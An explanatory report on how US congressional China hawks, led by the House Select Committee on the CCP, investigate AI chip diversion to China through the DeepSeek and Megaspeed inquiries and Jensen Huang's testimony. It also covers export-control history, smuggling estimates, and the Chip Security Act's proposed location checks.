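# Congressional China hawks and AI chips: the House Select Committee's investigations and the bills against smuggling

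## The Select Committee and the export controls on AI chips

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also known as the Select Committee on China, investigates China's conduct and recommends policy in response. It began work in 2023, and since 2025 it has focused much of its attention on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Its leaders are among the China hawks in Congress, members of both parties who treat China as the main rival in AI and want tighter limits on what it can buy from the United States.

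The hawks' main tool is export controls, rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods to certain countries or companies. They think these rules should keep the best American AI chips out of China but now let some through. They blame the executive branch, which writes and enforces the rules, and Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the chips.

### Why chips

Building a leading AI model requires data, good engineers, electricity and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of these for a foreign government to withhold. Developers train a large model on many chips wired together to work as one machine, and the largest such clusters hold hundreds of thousands. They need more chips to serve the model to users. US firms, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design the best chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them, but US rules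 also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American software or machinery, and advanced chip factories depend on both.

A chip is also a physical object with a serial number, and customs officers can hold it at a port. A trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost, and research ideas spread through papers and the people who know them. That is why the hawks press so hard for controls on hardware. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, presented chip controls as important to preserving America's technological and economic lead as well as its security.

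One weakness in the reasoning is that an AI company needs the computation rather than the chip itself, and it can buy that computation over the internet from a chip that stays in Malaysia.

### The controls from 2022 onwards

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and grants or refuses licences. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review the applications.

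In October 2022, under President Joe Biden, BIS began requiring a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and made clear that it would refuse most requests. A chip needed a licence if it crossed both of two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These chips kept the calculating speed of its best chips but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

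In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with tests of total computing performance and performance relative to the chip's area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. It also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they were buying. Nvidia then produced the H20, which computes far more slowly than its best chips but has fast memory, a combination that suits running a trained model better than training a new one. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

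BIS twice set technical limits on chip exports, and each time Nvidia built a product just under them. Hawks think Nvidia was working against the purpose of the law. But it was equally obeying the law's text, and a regulator who sets numerical limits should expect engineers to design products that just meet them.

Under President Donald Trump, the administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 opened the way to case-by-case licences for the H200, a much stronger chip. It still bars the newer Blackwell generation. The legal trade in H200s has been small so far. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Nvidia has said that licences from May 2026 drew little interest, and less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter came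 from H200 sales in China. That figure covers only declared sales, so it does not show how many chips arrive by other means.

### How chips get past the controls

Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a buyer or country for which it had no licence. It is commonly called smuggling, though most of the work is paperwork rather than physically hiding chips.

Smuggled chips usually reach China through a third country. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to distributors and data-centre operators, and with each sale Nvidia knows less about where the chips will end up. Under the 2023 rules, most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia needed no licence unless they had a parent company in China or another restricted country. A firm there can order servers, take lawful delivery and then illegally ship them to China after the American exporter has completed its sale.

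Two kinds of deception make this easier:

- **Shell buyers.** Someone registers a company with no real business of its own, and it places the order on behalf of a customer who could not. The shell hides the Chinese parent that would have triggered the licence requirement, and its owners can close it before anyone asks questions.
- **False end-user declarations.** Exporters ask customers to state who will use the goods and where. A smuggler names a plausible data centre. Somebody has to visit the site to disprove the claim, and BIS has long had only about a dozen officers abroad to make such visits.

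Chinese developers can use advanced American chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips in foreign data centres. For years no export rule applied to this remote access. On November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using the chips this way, which the Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reported with approval. The rule is too new for anyone to judge its effect, but a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them, so data centre operators will have to find out who their customers really are.

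The diversion of some AI chips to China is no longer seriously disputed. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, described a closed interview with Nvidia's chief executive. According to Meeks, Huang had earlier denied diversion but agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China this way. The argument now is about how many chips were diverted and who was at fault.

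### What the Select Committee can and cannot do

The House created the committee on January 10, 2023, passing *H. Res. 11* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) by 365 votes to 65. All the votes against came from Democrats, some of whom feared that the panel would feed hostility towards Asian Americans, but 146 Democrats voted in favour. In the floor debate, Gallagher (*Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, 2023) recalled the diplomat George Kennan's view that the Soviet threat was the greatest task American diplomacy had faced, and called the Chinese Communist Party "an even greater test".

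Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, was the committee's first chairman. *GOP pick to lead House China committee vows to win 'new Cold War'* (Harris, 2023) reported that the committee would focus on China's military modernisation, threats to Taiwan and defence supply chains. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over in April 2024 when Gallagher left Congress. AI chips became central to the committee's work under Moolenaar, with a 2025 report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and a 2026 inquiry into Nvidia and one of its customers, Megaspeed.

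The panel has 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. The House created it to investigate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 118th Congress (2023-2024)*, and set it up again in January 2025 with what the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* describes as a new investigative jurisdiction. It can hold hearings, publish reports and write public letters. Its *Rules of the Select Committee* also provide for subpoenas, and in April 2025 it subpoenaed three Chinese state telecom companies.

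The Select Committee cannot amend a bill and send it to the House floor. Export control bills go through the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, and the Senate Banking Committee, whose senior Democrat is Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. Another route is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone.

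The Select Committee's influence therefore depends on getting other people to act. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credited it with warning Wall Street and Silicon Valley about their investments in China, and with getting the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages. The committee also played a leading role in drafting the law that would force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, and the consultant Michael Wessel argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* that freedom from legislative duties was an advantage, because it let the panel look at China policy as a whole and give other committees a start on their bills. That seems right, but the lack of legislative duties also means that a thorough investigation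 can produce nothing more than a press release if the Foreign Affairs or Banking committee has other priorities.

### Whether it survives January 2027

A select committee expires at the end of each Congress unless the House renews it. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so they will decide in January 2027 whether to renew this one.

Meeks, the likely next chairman of Foreign Affairs, is among the members trying to bring the China panel under that committee, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Meeks says Foreign Affairs is ready to oversee the administration's China policy itself; the change would also enlarge the committee he expects to lead. Moolenaar, the panel's chairman, has asked the House to keep it. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement issued days after the election, he cited nearly four years of bipartisan work and growing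 urgency in the contest over AI. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not indicated a preference when The Straits Times published *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia* (2026) on November 10.

Doshi and Wessel want Democrats to renew the committee but change its name, rhetoric and purpose. They concede the critics' point that it overlaps with the standing committees. Their proposed programme has five parts: domestic renewal, protection from subsidised Chinese exports, human rights, alliances, and realistic cooperation with China on problems that include AI. Export controls do not appear in any of the five headings, so even a renewed committee might spend less time on chips than Moolenaar's has.

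The committee's future is separate from that of chip policy, however. Jeffries told reporters that he "strongly supports" restrictions on chip sales to China in the final defence bill.

### What the hawks believe

Moolenaar has stated the position plainly: "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." It rests on the belief that AI is as much a military technology as a commercial one, and that whoever leads in it will hold a lasting advantage. Outside experts who testify for tighter controls use Cold War comparisons. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the Select Committee in April 2026 that supplying such chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). In January testimony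 to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, likened relaxing the controls to selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet.

These comparisons are imperfect because a submarine's propulsion system has one use, while the same AI chip can run a weapons simulation or a shopping app. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but Moolenaar also worries about commercial companies with military ties. In the Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), extracts from a television interview, the chairman objected to Megaspeed's partnership with the internet company Alibaba, which the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company. If firms like Alibaba let the military use their computing power, Nvidia's assurance is irrelevant. If their military ties are looser, a blanket ban also blocks a lot of harmless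 commerce.

Industry groups instead argue that stricter laws would stifle innovation and hand leadership in AI to competitors. They reason that Chinese firms that cannot buy American chips will buy from Huawei, which will use the extra revenue to improve its own. The hawks are betting that the chips China loses now matter more than the domestic industry it builds as a result.

In the same interview, which the Select Committee on China published in November 2026, Moolenaar based several demands on these premises. He said that the government must know where exported chips go, that American companies must have first access to chips, and that there must be no smuggling or remote use. He argued that Congress should write these requirements into law because companies need certainty and a later administration could reverse a regulation. The Chip Security Act addresses where the chips are, while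 the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act address who may buy them.

### A camp that splits over Trump

Support for these aims runs across both parties and both chambers.

| Member | Party and seat | Place in the chip debate |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar | Republican, House, Michigan | Chairs the Select Committee |
| Brian Mast | Republican, House, Florida | Chairs House Foreign Affairs; sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act |
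| Tom Cotton | Republican, Senate, Arkansas | Sponsors the Chip Security Act in the Senate |
| Jim Banks | Republican, Senate, Indiana | Sponsors the GAIN AI Act |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Democrat, House, Illinois | Senior Democrat on the Select Committee until January 2026 |
| Bill Foster | Democrat, House, Illinois | A physicist; co-leads the Chip Security Act in the House |
| Elizabeth Warren | Democrat, Senate, Massachusetts | Senior Democrat on Senate Banking |
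| Gregory Meeks | Democrat, House, New York | Senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs |

Ro Khanna of California, the Select Committee's current senior Democrat, fits the camp less well. He replaced Krishnamoorthi, who was running for the Senate (The Washington Times, 2026). Khanna was the only Democrat on the panel to vote against the TikTok bill in 2024 and visited China in 2025, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026). In September 2026 the committee's Democrats publicised a hearing on a binding and verifiable agreement between the United States and China on catastrophic AI risks (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Supporting such an agreement is compatible with supporting chip controls, but the emphasis differs from Moolenaar's.

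The sharper division is over Trump. Republican hawks present their bills as a way to make his policies permanent. Moolenaar praises the administration for barring Blackwell sales and prosecuting smugglers, but criticises the Commerce Department. He asked why it had gone a year without updating its Entity List, the register of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. Commerce answers to Trump, so Moolenaar is carefully criticising the administration without naming the president.

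Democrats criticise Trump by name. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said in September 2026 that Trump was the first president to negotiate away export controls to the Chinese. Meeks blames the administration for failing to vet H200 licence applications properly and for adopting no new rules against smuggling. The White House replied to Schumer that Democrats had let critical technology flow overseas under Biden, and that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Both sides can find support in the record, since the administration has loosened the rules for the H200 but kept them tight for Blackwell.

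The two parties still work together on legislation despite the quarrel. Senate Republicans agreed to put Cotton's bill into the defence bill. Schumer and the Republican Pete Ricketts jointly wrote another measure in the defence bill that would press allied countries to stop selling chip-making equipment to China.

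## What the committee's investigations found about DeepSeek and Nvidia

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivalled those of the leading American firms. On April 16, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, its investigation of the company. The committee charged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers, copied American models and runs on restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence for these charges is uneven, and there is less evidence of smuggled chips than the publicity suggested.

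### User data and censorship

The charge about user data is the easiest to check, because DeepSeek's own privacy policy places all of that data on servers in mainland China, as Huot-Marchand noted in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (2025). The committee added that the data travels through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. It concluded that the website and app are a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. Storing the data in China lets the authorities demand it, but isn't evidence that they have done so. The charge also applies only to DeepSeek's own service, since anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that American models take in users' data too, and that their makers don't explain how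 they use it.

The committee found that DeepSeek shapes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The Republican press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) states that "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated", which, read literally, covers answers on every subject. Huot-Marchand gives a narrower version, in which DeepSeek censored or distorted 85 percent of its answers to politically sensitive questions. Even this figure depends on which questions the testers chose. DeepSeek's censorship is well established, but 85 percent is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

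### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs much less than building the same abilities from scratch. The committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models.

The committee's main witness was OpenAI, which said that reasoning structures and phrase patterns in DeepSeek's outputs resembled those of its own models. It said it had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's rules against distillation. The committee also accused DeepSeek's staff of buying accounts under false pretences.

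OpenAI can inspect its own usage logs, so it is well placed to know, but it also competes with DeepSeek. The resemblance to ChatGPT is weak evidence, because any model trained on the web will pick up some habits from the ChatGPT text published there. Records of the accounts would be much stronger evidence. Breaking a company's terms of use is also not obviously "stealing", as the committee calls it. In February 2026 Anthropic, another American competitor, accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. That accusation makes the charge more believable but does not settle how DeepSeek built R1.

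### The 60,000 chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips, and that it reportedly uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from export to China. On April 15, the day before the committee published, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. "Currently restricted" chips therefore included some that Nvidia had been selling there lawfully.

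The committee took its count from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors (Claims Journal, 2025). This is an outside estimate, and nobody has published an inventory. *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* breaks the total down by model, which considerably changes how to interpret it.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
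|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

About 50,000 of the 60,000 chips were models that DeepSeek could have bought legally at some point. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, say they acquired their A100s and H800s before Washington blocked sales of each model, according to Fortune (2025). That is consistent with High-Flyer's known supercomputer, which CyberScoop describes as having 10,000 A100s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues in *The H20 Problem* that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the chips behind R1 and its predecessor V3, and blames the government for updating its rules too slowly. If that is right, DeepSeek's success supports tighter limits on legal sales more than it supports a crackdown on smugglers.

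The smuggling allegation concerns the 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek could have obtained them through intermediaries, or it could have rented them abroad, which was legal at the time. US officials were reportedly looking into purchases through Singapore. The broadcaster CNA linked a Singapore fraud case to those inquiries but did not give a source. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore had grown from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years. This growth is less suspicious than it looks, because Nvidia says customers billed in Singapore have their goods shipped elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan.

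### How each party presented the findings

The two parties issued separate press releases on the same day, and their wording differs on the claim with the weakest evidence. The Republicans wrote that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The Democrats instead wrote "was likely trained" in *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Their wording is closer to the committee's own finding. They also left out the 85 percent figure.

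They also left out an item headed "Corporate Complicity", in which the Republicans accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of ordering a modified chip specifically to exploit loopholes in the October 2023 rules. "Complicity" is a strong word for designing a chip to meet a legal limit. Both releases listed the 60,000 chips under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement", which was firmer than the committee's conclusion that DeepSeek "may" have evaded export controls to get them.

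### Recommendations, replies and later letters

The committee recommended that the government expand export controls, enforce them better and deal with the risks of Chinese AI models. These recommendations included more money for BIS, and protection and cash rewards for people who report violations. The committee also wanted the government to prevent, and prepare for, "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. An unnamed American AI executive had told the committee that the US lead was closer to three months than the 18 months some in the industry claimed.

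Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia at the same time, asking about its customers in 11 Asian countries. Nvidia replied publicly that it follows the government's directions on what it can sell and where "to the letter". DeepSeek did not respond to Huot-Marchand's requests for comment.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, had warned in March 2025 against treating DeepSeek's achievements as merely stolen technology and propaganda, and credited the company with genuine technical breakthroughs. The committee's four findings barely allow for such breakthroughs. They would be less useful to policymakers if the breakthroughs were real, because export controls cannot take away techniques the company has already developed.

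By January 2026 the committee had obtained internal documents from Nvidia, which Moolenaar described in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the letter, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency, and Nvidia staff had noted internally that the full training of V3 took only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours.

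These documents are better evidence than anything the committee cited about chips in April 2025, because they come from Nvidia itself. They strengthen the complaint that Nvidia helped a Chinese competitor. But they weaken the suggestion that DeepSeek needed smuggled chips, because the H800 was legal to sell for most of 2023. Ten thousand H800s could do that much computing in under 12 days. The figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, so DeepSeek certainly used more computing. CSIS's *DeepSeek* notes the same omission in the low cost estimates for the model. It is still unknown how much more computing DeepSeek used, and on which chips.

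### Megaspeed

The committee's second major inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's best chips in very large numbers and rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show imports of at least $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips, up to November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, Thairath Online reported.

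Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not the amount Megaspeed spent on chips. The hardware orders include $578 million for 2,362 servers with H100 chips and $547 million for 2,248 servers with H200s.

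Much of the demand came from Alibaba. The records list its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a customer for computing services, with refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for another 440. One of its agreements covers 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers, which suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers with Alibaba in mind.

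None of this was necessarily illegal, because the rules did not yet cover remote access. Reuters found nothing in the records about hardware reaching China, and could not establish who had used the computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The case against it depends on whether the chips are where they should be, and here the evidence is more troubling:

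- US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.
- Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. They found empty server racks and no chips, as Soeriaatmadja reported in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026).
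- Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, Bloomberg reported.

The Shanghai report matters most because the United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so someone diverted those chips. Serial numbers could show whether they came from Megaspeed's stock. Empty racks are more ambiguous, since a company may have moved its servers to another site or never taken delivery.

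### From Commerce to Justice

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce, Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Also according to the statement, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

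The reason for the transfer is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account from unnamed officials. According to that account, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The investigators declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often ask regulators to stand back from a criminal case, so the pause alone doesn't suggest wrongdoing. Singapore's complaint that it got little help after asking Washington for it in September 2025 is harder to explain.

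Commerce put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but made no finding that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex. As of December 1, 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against anyone at Megaspeed or Nvidia.

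By then Congress had its own inquiry. On November 4 Moolenaar, Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked Jensen Huang to a closed briefing. They wrote again on November 12, this time to Teter and Kessler as well. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) also demands that Congress add four export control bills to the defence bill. Lawmakers also see a security risk in Jensen Huang's past relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence; China calls the accusations groundless. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia that month and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed for his return.

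### Three days of questioning

On December 1 the leaders of the Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours. Huang said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had complied with every export control law. He also said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia's chips.

The Republican majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) lists facts that Huang could not supply, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company and why it had stopped selling to it. Two days later, at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Huang did explain why the sales had stopped. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026),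 he said that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and come away thinking that Megaspeed was keeping the inspectors from some of the boxes. Huang may have refreshed his memory between the two sessions, but his answer hurts Nvidia's defence either way, because it means Nvidia had a specific reason for suspicion in mid-2025.

Huang conceded the most on smuggling in general. In 2025, when not under oath, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1 he told the House members that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. On December 3 he told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. When Elizabeth Warren accused him of having lied earlier, he denied it, saying he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

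In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang similarly said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. A company that made few checks could truthfully say this, because the claim is only about what Nvidia believed. The useful question for investigators is therefore what Nvidia's compliance staff knew about Megaspeed, and when. Huang repeatedly said that Teter handled such matters.

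Teter gave his interview on December 2. The only detailed account of it so far is Moolenaar's, which the Select Committee on China published that evening. Moolenaar said that Teter could not answer basic questions about Nvidia's dealings with companies linked to Alice Huang, and that his testimony differed from Jensen Huang's on diversion and on Chinese military use of the chips. Moolenaar is also advocating new legislation, so these discrepancies need checking against the transcripts. He and Mast released Jensen Huang's transcript on December 4 and accused him of "willful blindness". However, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) also noted that he accepted the need for strong licensing rules.

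Lutnick is due to give a transcribed interview on December 17. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he fails to appear. Senators have also talked of calling Nvidia's board members. Meeks plans to have House Foreign Affairs hear from Lutnick and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, in the new year. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026), Meeks told reporters Huang had testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia. If so, Trump's assurance that there were no national security concerns was not based on interviews with Nvidia's staff, who were best placed to know.

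### How many chips smugglers move

Prosecutors have got further in other cases. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under Trump. The largest became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. According to the indictment, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and passed some of them on to China, while dummy servers were set out for inspectors to find. Prosecutors traced at least $510 million of servers to China, sent there over a few weeks in spring 2025.

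Estimates of the total trade vary widely. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes paid $1.7 million for 56 restricted chips, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would amount to fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

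The best-known annual estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It used press reports and other public evidence of known smuggling operations, plus an allowance for undetected ones. The range is wide because that allowance is largely guesswork. Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 chips in under three years, so finding out where its servers went could change the estimate substantially.

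## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act would create a general requirement to keep track of AI chips after they lawfully leave the United States. No such requirement exists now, so investigators have had to use customs data and empty racks to work out where Megaspeed's servers went.

Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later. Congressional records list eight House sponsors, four from each party, including Foster, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi. Foster had wanted to go further, and Reuters reported that month that his plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill only asked the Commerce Department to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips.

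### From one required check to a choice of checks

The 2025 text would require every covered chip to have location verification before export, using whatever techniques were feasible when the bill became law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

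*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version and compares their deadlines with the earlier ones. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) describes the types of check that the committee's version would allow.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on each chip | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable |
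| Accepted methods | Any feasible way of verifying location | Commerce chooses; options include on-site audits, company attestations and location pings |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Duty to report | When a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | When a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after time for repairs |
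| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them |
| Register of chips, locations and users | Optional for Commerce | Optional for Commerce |

Most of these changes weaken the bill, but the duty to report became stronger. Under the committee's version, a failed location check is itself reportable. This matters because a company that never looks for diversion will rarely come across "credible information" of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are currently not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. The rules forbid exporters to avoid such knowledge deliberately,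 but that is hard to prove. A failed check would put the company on notice that its chips may have been diverted.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. If so, it had done so by July 2025, when a draft in the U.S. House of Representatives already had the one-year deadline and the list of alternative checks. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga acknowledged using "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration.

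The 2025 bill covers the AI chips that already fall under the export rules, and computers that contain them. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the defence bill. It would limit the requirement to products designed or marketed for data centres, leaving out ordinary processors and network switches. It would also let Commerce set different checks for different regions and companies. The attestation option would apply only when an American company or one of its subsidiaries keeps continuous control of the chips, for example when an American cloud company runs its own data centre in Malaysia.

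The June text also says Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks, whereas the March text made that duty compulsory. Commerce would therefore decide which checks to require, whether companies must report a failure, and whether to keep a register.

The Congressional Budget Office expects that BIS would need ten more staff under the committee's version, which would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It based both estimates on the work of writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Ten people doing that work could not also inspect data centres across Asia, so exporters or private auditors would have to do most of the checking.

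### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms which chip replied, and records how long the round trip took.
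4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The maximum distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 500 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

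An operator can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply or sending it by a longer route. Making the chip seem nearer is much harder, because no signal can travel faster than light. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 1.5 times its speed in fibre, a signal could cover only 750 km each way in the example. The chip also can't prepare its answer in advance, because the answer depends on a random number that arrives with the challenge.

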